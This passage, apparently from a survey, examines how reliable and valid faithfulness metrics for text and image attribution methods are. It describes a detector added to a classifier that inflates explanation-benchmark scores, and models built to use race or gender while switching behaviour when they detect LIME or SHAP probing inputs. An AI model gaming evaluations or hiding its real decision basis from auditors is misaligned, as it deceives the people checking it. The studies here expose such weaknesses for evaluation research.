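The correct explanations of both linear models then have a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the limits is difficult because ten tokens can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. For longer texts, the software builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets, but one set of news articles needed 1,000. With five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so a thousand such texts would take about a week.

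One study tested eight attribution methods on 12 language models from the BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the highest achievable faithfulness score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model but poor for the second.

The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agreed on longer texts. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

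| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. Researchers comparing several methods on one model can therefore usually skip normalisation.

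Edin and colleagues found 11 studies in leading venues, including Resck and colleagues', that compared unnormalised scores across models. Resck and colleagues' classifier scored lower on comprehensiveness than the attention-trained model, and the models' different score limits are another reason not to blame LIME's explanations for this. The same caution applies to Hase and colleagues' comparison of training methods.

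Normalisation doesn't remove the unfamiliar inputs, because the search for the limits uses masked text too. It also doesn't explain the remaining differences between models. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that attribution methods can't represent, since these methods mostly assume that words act independently.

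### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A score can also rise when the explanation stays exactly the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this by adding a detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector was trained to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the words of an explanation or the text left after removing them. The system then works as follows:

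1. For a complete text, it returns the classifier's normal prediction.
2. For an explanation's words alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
3. For the remaining text, it gives that class a probability of 0.

In the running example, a perfect detector would raise A's comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.92 and improve its sufficiency from 0.22 to −0.08. B would get the same scores, and so would an explanation that selected "A", "the" and "is", if the detector had learned to recognise that kind of selection.

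The gains were still large, although real detectors make mistakes. The table gives the results on film reviews, with sufficiency converted to ERASER's sign convention. The classifier's F1 on the original reviews was 92.4 throughout.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | With the detector | Sufficiency | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
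| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Sufficiency scores had little room to improve. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the detector raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.10 to 0.75, compared with 0.31 for LIME without the detector.

The demonstration is clearest for attention, which needs only the original text. Running LIME on the complete system might give different explanations, because the detector could react to LIME's deletions.

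EVAL-X is also easy to fool. It was designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues selected the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the classifier's predicted label. They used no other information about the classifier. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten of these words and 92.4% accurate with 100, almost matching the classifier's own 92.5%. By Hsia and colleagues' criterion, a drop of more than 10% would have exposed the encoding. Such explanations can therefore look sensible and score well without showing how the classifier reached its answer.

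Hsia and colleagues argue that systems like these matter even if honest researchers don't build them, because a benchmark exists to be optimised and real effort to raise its scores should produce real progress. Less extreme forms of optimisation are already common. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the words that give the best score, limiting the search to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Choosing the best of many random selections beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A more careful search, which starts from ten random selections and improves each by small changes, did better still.

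Hase and colleagues consider it acceptable to choose an explanation for its high faithfulness score if the model has trained on masked text, since the scores then depend mostly on what the model learned. This would be reasonable if the scores measured faithfulness correctly, but even then the high score wouldn't be independent evidence for the explanation.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a neural network to produce explanations that do well on ten faithfulness metrics. The network learns from existing methods' explanations that pass a threshold on all ten, and it is also rewarded for attribution scores that match the effects of removing groups of features. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it had the best overall results on the same ten metrics. This shows that a network can learn to satisfy the metrics, but a fair test of its faithfulness would need a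 measure not used in training.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics, assuming that some set of scores correctly predicts the effect of removing any group of words. Simple models can violate that assumption. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its output if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful", and 0.3 if it contains both "truly" and "moving". In a review with all four words, removing "superb" or "wonderful" alone has no effect, while removing "truly" or "moving" alone lowers the output by 0.3. "Truly" must therefore score higher than "superb", and "moving" higher than "wonderful". But removing both "superb" and "wonderful" lowers the output by 0.6, while removing both "truly" and "moving" lowers it by only 0.3, so the first pair must have the higher total. No set of scores can satisfy all three conditions.

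## How reliable the metrics are

Nobody can look up a person's true intelligence, so psychologists check whether a test's results are at least consistent. In the standard theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies the concept of reliability to explanation metrics, where reliability is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from variance in true scores. If true faithfulness varies across explanations with a variance of 0.04 and measurement error adds 0.01, reliability is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. True scores are unobservable, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between measurements. Agreement doesn't establish validity,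 because a metric that counted the letters in the highlighted words would be perfectly consistent without measuring faithfulness.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies psychology's four kinds of reliability to metrics. It treats the neural network as the person taking the tests, each attribution method as a test, the metric as the scoring scheme, and each input as a rater who administers all the tests.

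| Kind of reliability | Question about an explanation metric |
|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does it rank the attribution methods in the same order on different inputs? |
| Inter-method | Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from input to input? |
| Internal consistency | Do metrics that claim to measure the same thing give similar scores? |
| Test-retest | Does repeating the measurement give the same score? |

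Inter-method reliability measures whether different explanation methods tend to score high on the same texts and low on the same texts. It could therefore be high even for two methods that highlight completely different words.

### A test on 10,000 small pictures

Tomsett and colleagues trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The classifier labeled 86% of the test images correctly. They explained its outputs for all 10,000 test images with plain gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP. They also included an edge detector, whose maps look like attributions but can't explain the classifier because the detector never uses it.

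The researchers scored the maps in three ways. The first, AOPC, replaces pixels starting with the most relevant and averages the fall in the classifier's confidence. The second starts with the least relevant pixels, so a smaller fall is better. The third measures the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. They ran each test twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

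The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for the rankings of methods on different images.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
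| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, though there is no strict cut-off. The highest value here is 0.48. With this many images, alpha is almost equal to the average rank correlation between pairs of images. Suppose four methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one image and 1, 4, 2, 3 on another. The correlation between these rankings is 0.4, slightly more than the highest alpha without the edge detector.

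Including the edge detector raised the best alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because it ranked near the bottom on most images. A metric can therefore look more reliable just because the comparison includes an obviously bad method. The replacement colour matters even more. It also changed which method scored best on average when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, from gradient times input with the mean colour to SHAP with random colours.

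Internal consistency was poor too. For SHAP, the single-pixel correlation was unrelated to the score for removing the most relevant pixels first (a correlation of 0.00), and the highest value for any method was 0.34. Scores for the two orders of removal correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the method, but a high score is good in one order and bad in the other. If the researchers used the raw scores, a positive correlation means that maps which did well on an image in one test tended to do badly in the other. The classifier may lose confidence on some images whichever pixels change. That could also explain why inter-method reliability was fairly high for removing the most relevant pixels first, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 without the edge detector.

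### Why the order of removal reversed the ranking

When pixels were replaced with the average colour, starting with the most relevant, gradient times input ranked first. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, it ranked last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. Tomsett and colleagues describe the two rankings as opposite and found two likely causes.

One problem is specific to images. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge also destroys little, because the edge is still visible at a different contrast. Attribution maps that resemble outlines therefore score well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, and badly when the most relevant are replaced first.

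The other cause is negative scores. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the least-relevant-first test removes these pixels first. Removing them should raise the classifier's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so it could barely rise. Both methods did worse than random removal overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

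Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task, and they present their results as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable, not as a general finding about them. They recommend that users repeat the checks on their own data and model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the study as showing that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another, but results from a single classifier can't establish such a general claim.

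Later results on images support the narrower reading. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square and measured how much of an attribution fell on the photographs of the target class. For ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars and 0.71 on a mixture of 1,000 classes. For VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. A metric can evidently be reliable for one model and unreliable for another. Fresz and colleagues also derived several related metrics from the same squares, and these still ranked the attribution methods differently. They note that a method could get a perfect score by crediting a single pixel, so even an alpha of 0.88 is little evidence of validity.

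### Metrics that disagree about text

These problems also affect text, except for the one involving edges. A text classifier can be so confident that removing words that count against its prediction makes no difference. Hase and colleagues showed that the score also depends on how the software removes words. Removing the least relevant words first is similar to measuring sufficiency, which keeps the top words and discards the rest. The reversal on images therefore corresponds to a conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

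In one example, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four attributions for a film-review classifier on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". It uses sufficiency and a decision-flip metric, which measures the share of words that must be removed, most important first, before the predicted label changes. LIME ranked first on the decision-flip metric and last on sufficiency. The reverse was true of an attribution that scores each word by the effect of deleting it.

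Both results could be correct. A word can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that faithfulness metrics can conflict even without noise. But the sentence has only nine words, so three of the five cut-offs that Chan and colleagues take from ERASER come to less than one word, and part of the ranking may depend on rounding.

To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric gives a real attribution a better score than a random one. Zhao and Aletras later used it to compare hard and soft removal. Chan and colleagues paired 8,000 real attributions with random ones for each model and dataset. The table averages their results over three datasets.

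| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words needed to change the label | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

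The last metric scores only 8.1% largely because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes a label, so the real and the random attribution usually tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they are quick to compute and have the highest average diagnosticity.

This result supports the metrics only modestly, because even the best one fails in about one case in four to tell a real attribution from random numbers, which should be much easier than telling two real ones apart. Two metrics with similar success rates can also disagree. For BERT, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could disagree on up to half the pairs if they failed on different ones. Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. Zhao and Aletras used a different formula and different attribution methods, and their figure for comprehensiveness was only about half as high. Chan and colleagues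 didn't calculate alpha, so their results can't show whether metrics rank methods more consistently on text than on CIFAR-10.

Metrics for explanations written in sentences also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used two pass-or-fail faithfulness tests on the explanations that four language models gave for their answers to common-sense questions. On average, the two tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin flip.

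### Attribution methods that disagree

Attribution methods can disagree with each other even when the metrics used to evaluate them agree. LIME might credit "superb" and integrated gradients "truly", yet every metric could consistently score the same method higher. Metrics disagree when they rank the methods differently, for example if comprehensiveness favours LIME and sufficiency favours integrated gradients.

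Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They tested DistilBERT and an older recurrent network, the BiLSTM, training each three times. The table shows average tau on film-review sentences (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDb). Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP.

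| Methods compared | BiLSTM, sentences | DistilBERT, sentences | BiLSTM, reviews | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

On DistilBERT, even the two approximations of SHAP rank words in almost unrelated orders, as measured by Kendall's tau. But tau gives a pair of filler words the same weight as a pair of important ones. If two methods ranked the top ten words of a 200-word review identically and the other 190 at random, tau would be only about 0.10. Neely and colleagues show a sentence where tau averages 0.01 although most of the heat maps highlight roughly the same words. Review length doesn't fully explain the low values, because the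 BiLSTM's values on the same reviews are much higher. In a 20-word sentence, agreement on just the top three words would give a tau of about 0.28, so values near 0.05 on short sentences do suggest real disagreement.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement between explanations. Most named different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Almost none compared the scores themselves, because different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to a news classifier, using the top 11 words in each text. Rank agreement, the share of those words that two methods place in exactly the same position, was mostly below 0.1. This measure is so strict that moving the last word to the top of an otherwise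 identical list reduces agreement to zero. Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient times input.

Twenty-one of the data scientists had run into disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement doesn't show that the methods are right.

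Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Gradient norms measure sensitivity, for example, while gradient times input measures contribution. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, so they reject validating one method by its correlation with another. They propose instead that people check whether explanations fit human intuition, which would measure plausibility.

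### Repeated runs and random seeds

Tomsett and colleagues left out test-retest reliability because their model and attribution methods were deterministic. Gradient times input gives the same scores every time for the same model and text. LIME deletes words at random, so its scores change slightly from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Metrics that use random replacements also vary between runs unless the seed is fixed.

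Retraining the model can cause larger changes. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four pre-trained language models on four datasets. They trained each combination twice, changing only the random starting weights of the layers added for classification. They used intersection over union to compare the two versions' top 25% of tokens on texts where both gave the same prediction. They also compared a trained model with one whose added layers had never been trained.

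| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that the two lists share about 72% of their words. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.14, so the explanations of the two trained models agree far more than chance would predict. The right-hand column is more worrying because, for plain gradients, two trained models agreed no more than a trained and an untrained one. Much of the stability therefore probably comes from the shared pre-trained network rather than from what the classifiers learned about the task.

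*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that different starting weights had a limited effect on attributions, though the effect was larger in longer sentences. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zafar and colleagues, because the paper used correlations between scores, which a few very high scores can dominate. The unit of explanation also matters. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences of film reviews and found that two versions of BERT had exactly the same top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases.

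Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task, each with a different seed, and kept those with statistically equal accuracy. They explained the models with LRP and correlated each explanation with the average of the others. In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", which determined its class. The correlations were close to 1, with nearly all the relevance on the name. In a variant, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Sentences in that class had no word that explained the label, just as an inoffensive post has nothing for annotators to highlight. The correlation for that class fell to around 0.7, which corresponds to only about 0.5 between two individual models if all pairs are about equally similar.

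Attributions that differ between seeds aren't necessarily wrong. When a review contains redundant evidence, two models may rely on different words, and a faithful method should then give different explanations. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, argue that researchers should report the distribution of explanations over equally accurate models. This is good advice for studying what models learn from the training data, but someone who received a decision from one particular model needs the explanation of that model.

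### Reliable averages and unreliable single scores

A metric can rank methods reliably over a dataset even when that ranking is a poor predictor of which method scores better on a single example. Suppose method A beats method B on comprehensiveness by an average of 0.05 over 2,000 reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the difference across reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 0.04 to 0.06, so A is clearly better on average. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores better on only about 58% of the reviews. Adding more reviews would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't increase that percentage.

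In Tomsett and colleagues' image results, scores varied widely between images, but the confidence intervals around the averages were so narrow that they barely showed on the plots. The averages also depend on the mix of inputs. For example, pictures of frogs scored better than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

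The same reasoning applies to Chan and colleagues' figures. If a metric gives a real attribution a better score than a random one on 75% of texts, and the texts are independent, the real attribution will score better on most texts in a sample of five about 90% of the time, and in a sample of 100 almost every time. The metric is then reliable enough to show that a method beats random scores, but it still ranks the two attributions wrongly on a quarter of individual texts.

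Averaging removes only random errors. The edge detector had an excellent average score over 10,000 images in the least-relevant-first test, and testing more images would not have revealed that its maps did not depend on the classifier.

A developer choosing one method for thousands of texts can reasonably go by the average, if the metric is valid. The average is much less useful to a loan applicant who receives a single explanation. In the example above, if she knows that her lender uses method A, she can conclude only that its explanation of her case has a 58% chance of scoring better than B's, not that either is accurate. A comprehensiveness score for her own explanation would be more specific, but another metric or another way of removing words might give the opposite result. If the explanation gives her income as the main reason, the lender can learn more by changing the income in her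 application and running the same model again, and can then tell her whether the decision changes.

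## Whether the metrics are valid

Reliability limits how valid a metric can be, but it doesn't guarantee any validity. In the standard theory of measurement, random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else, so a metric with a reliability of 0.8 can have a correlation of at most √0.8, or about 0.89, with true faithfulness. Token F1 against a fixed human rationale always gives the same explanation the same score, but if a model relies on words that people don't mark, that score will be low even when the explanation is faithful. Adding more texts of the same kind will only make the wrong result look more certain.

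### Four kinds of validity

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole property it is meant to measure. Comprehensiveness covers only part of faithfulness. It tests whether the prediction depends on the selected words, but not whether those words would be enough on their own to produce it or whether their scores are the right size. It covers even less of explanation quality. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven desirable properties of explanations (parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency), and comprehensiveness is meant to measure only fidelity.

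Measures have convergent validity if they agree with other measures of the same property. Tomsett and colleagues' single-pixel correlation and pixel-removal score were unrelated for SHAP, so they fail this test. Either at least one of them measures something other than faithfulness, or they measure different parts of it.

A measure has discriminant validity if it is unaffected by things it isn't supposed to measure. AOPC does badly here because it gives a correct explanation a higher score if the model relies mainly on one feature, as Edin and colleagues showed with linear models. The Pointing Game has the same weakness when used to measure faithfulness. Wang and Wang note that an edge detector, which ignores the classifier, would score highly on it because edges tend to lie on the object.

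A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with an independent standard that people accept as correct. Explanation metrics rarely have such a standard, because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network's output. Wang and Wang found that a photograph classifier's performance fell faster when they masked random pixels than when they masked the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for images. They attribute this to a flaw in the metric. They are probably right, because random scores contain no information about the classifier, but Grad-CAM could also have been highlighting the wrong pixels. Settling the question would require a classifier whose important features are known in advance.

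### Planted features that a model has to use

A known-answer test uses a classifier that is known to rely on particular features. Adding a feature that always matches the label, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, does not guarantee that the model will learn to use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a model trained on an earlier benchmark, in which the background of each photograph revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The model was accurate with only the background visible, but also with only the animal visible. An attribution to the animal could therefore have been correct, although the benchmark would have counted it as an error.

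They solve this by first weakening the link between the original features and the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature according to the new labels. A model that ignores the planted feature can have an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*), which is 50% when *r* is 0.5, so any model that does much better than 50% in that case must be using it. On 200 test pictures, a model limited to 50% expected accuracy would score 60% or more by luck only about 0.3% of the time, and 95% practically never.

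A model can also use the feature's absence. If only the positive class has a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is good evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to the corner as correct in both classes.

They trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish pairs of bird species, altering images with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. For the 70% of classifiers with a test accuracy above 95%, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the region when it covered 40% of the image. It also did better when the watermark was more visible, although developers most need help with the artefacts they can't see.

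For text, the researchers used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In two other versions, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label. They trained a recurrent network with attention 11 times on each version, and its accuracy was always above 97%.

| Articles that match the label | Words | Share of text | Share of attention (mean ± standard deviation) |
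|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4% |
| First half | Informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7% |
| First half | Uninformative articles | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0% |
| Second half | Informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4% |
| Second half | Uninformative articles | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3% |

The articles were the only evidence for the label, but they received just slightly more attention than their share of the text. In the last version, the useless articles received as much attention as the useful ones. A recurrent network passes information between neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" may pick up information about the "the" before it. That could explain how the network uses the articles, but a reader of the heat map would still identify the wrong words as the evidence.

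Rationale models did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' generator-encoder design and a later variant. When all the articles were informative, both models usually selected them with almost perfect precision. When only half were informative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but the older design in particular included uninformative ones and missed informative ones.

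These tests guarantee that the network uses at least some of the planted evidence. It could label a review correctly from one "the" without using the other nine, so an attribution that omits all of the articles is wrong, but one that omits most of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Planted shortcuts in ordinary reviews

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) set out to test attribution methods on classifiers that, like real ones, combine shortcuts with ordinary evidence. They begin with a sentence from a film review in which the gradient norm gives the name "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label can't tell from these scores whether she is right.

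They kept the original training data and added 20% more examples containing a shortcut made of invented tokens. There were three kinds:

- **Single token:** one token gives the label.
- **Token in context:** a token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens give the label by the order in which they appear.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the token alone would not predict the label.

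Two checks support the assumption that the model uses the shortcut. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, the trained models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same examples, so nothing else in the text could have given the label. In a further test, the shortcut always contradicted the original label, so relying on words such as "superb" would have hurt the model's performance. The results were very similar.

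Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives results on film-review sentences for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The special token for integrated gradients is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
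|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. Small settings can matter just as much. For BERT, averaging the signed derivatives instead of adding up their absolute values lowered precision on the single token from 0.99 to 0.41. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline from zeros to the mask token raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71, while increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

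The checks are weaker for shortcuts with two tokens. Every example in the synthetic test set contains both tokens, so a classifier that relied only on whichever came first would pass. The ordinary examples that contain only one of the tokens should discourage this, but they don't rule it out. An explanation with a precision of 0.5 could be correct for such a classifier. The results for single-token shortcuts don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that gradient times input is a poor choice for this BERT model. All the figures come from a single training run.

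Both of these studies tested attribution methods rather than metrics. Testing a metric would mean computing it on the same models and checking whether it ranks the methods in the same order as precision does. Zhou and colleagues recommend calibrating new metrics this way. The two rankings might differ. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, LIME scored better on comprehensiveness than simple gradients did on film reviews, whereas the gradient norm finds planted shortcuts in BERT at least as well as LIME does. The classifiers differ, so this is only a hint that comprehensiveness may favour methods that delete words.

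### Randomised models and the edge detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simpler test that needs no planted feature. They checked whether an attribution changes when the model does. In one version, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained photograph classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels in smaller image datasets and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were more than 95% accurate on their training data and no better than chance on new pictures. An attribution that looks the same for the original and the randomised network can't be showing what the original learned.

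Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar to the originals, and a person could still make out the bird. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit remains visible even if the gradient is random.

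An edge detector only marks sharp changes in brightness, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues show that a network with one layer of random filters produces edge-like gradient maps, because pixels along an edge activate the filters differently from pixels in uniform areas.

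These tests assume only that a randomised network makes its decisions differently from the trained one. This is a safe assumption, but the tests can only rule methods out, because a program that drew new random scores for every network would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model sees. Failure also needs some interpretation, because some scores should stay the same. For example, a black pixel may have contributed nothing to either network, so its score should be zero for both.

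### Telling equally accurate models apart

Models can make similar predictions in different ways, and a lender might use explanations to choose between them. Researchers call a set of such models a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that an evaluation should favour different explanations when the models work differently, and the same explanation when they work the same way on realistic inputs.

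They first criticise metrics that compare an explanation with a reference, which for a linear model is usually its weights. Suppose one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both features positive scores, with the higher score on the first, gets the top mark for both models on measures of rank and sign agreement. These measures miss the difference in how much the first feature matters. The problem in this example comes from ignoring the size of the scores, since the reference does differ between the two models.

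The argument is stronger against a human rationale, which doesn't change with the classifier. If 20 classifiers label the same review positive, the explanation with the best token F1 is identical for all 20, whatever each one relied on. Choosing explanations by their overlap with the rationale would therefore hide the differences that the lender wants to see. This applies to any fixed human reference, including a graded one from a hundred careful annotators.

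Rawal and colleagues' alternative metric, AXE, scores explanations without altering any inputs. For each case, it takes the features the explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for those similar cases. The score is how often this prediction is right.

Researchers tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. Each model used only race or gender to decide about real people, but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. Because the models were built this way, the correct explanation for each decision about a real person was known. The researchers compared AXE with two metrics that alter feature values, PGI for the most important features and PGU for the least important. Across ten combinations of dataset and attack, PGI failed to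 prefer the correct explanation three times, PGU failed seven times, and AXE never failed. In one of the lending tests, AXE gave 1.00 to explanations naming the protected feature and 0.68 to those naming the harmless one, while PGI scored the harmless one higher, at 0.148 compared with 0.032.

This is good evidence against relying on altered inputs when someone may have tampered with the model. It is weaker evidence for AXE in general, because each model used exactly one feature and each explanation named one. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model used it. If postcode and race always went together in the data, an explanation naming postcode would score as well as one naming race, even if the model had only used race.

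The test also assumes that a model's behaviour on artificial inputs doesn't matter, but infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency usually depend on that behaviour. This disagreement is about which facts an explanation should describe, so a more precise metric wouldn't resolve it.

### How three metrics choose three different explanations

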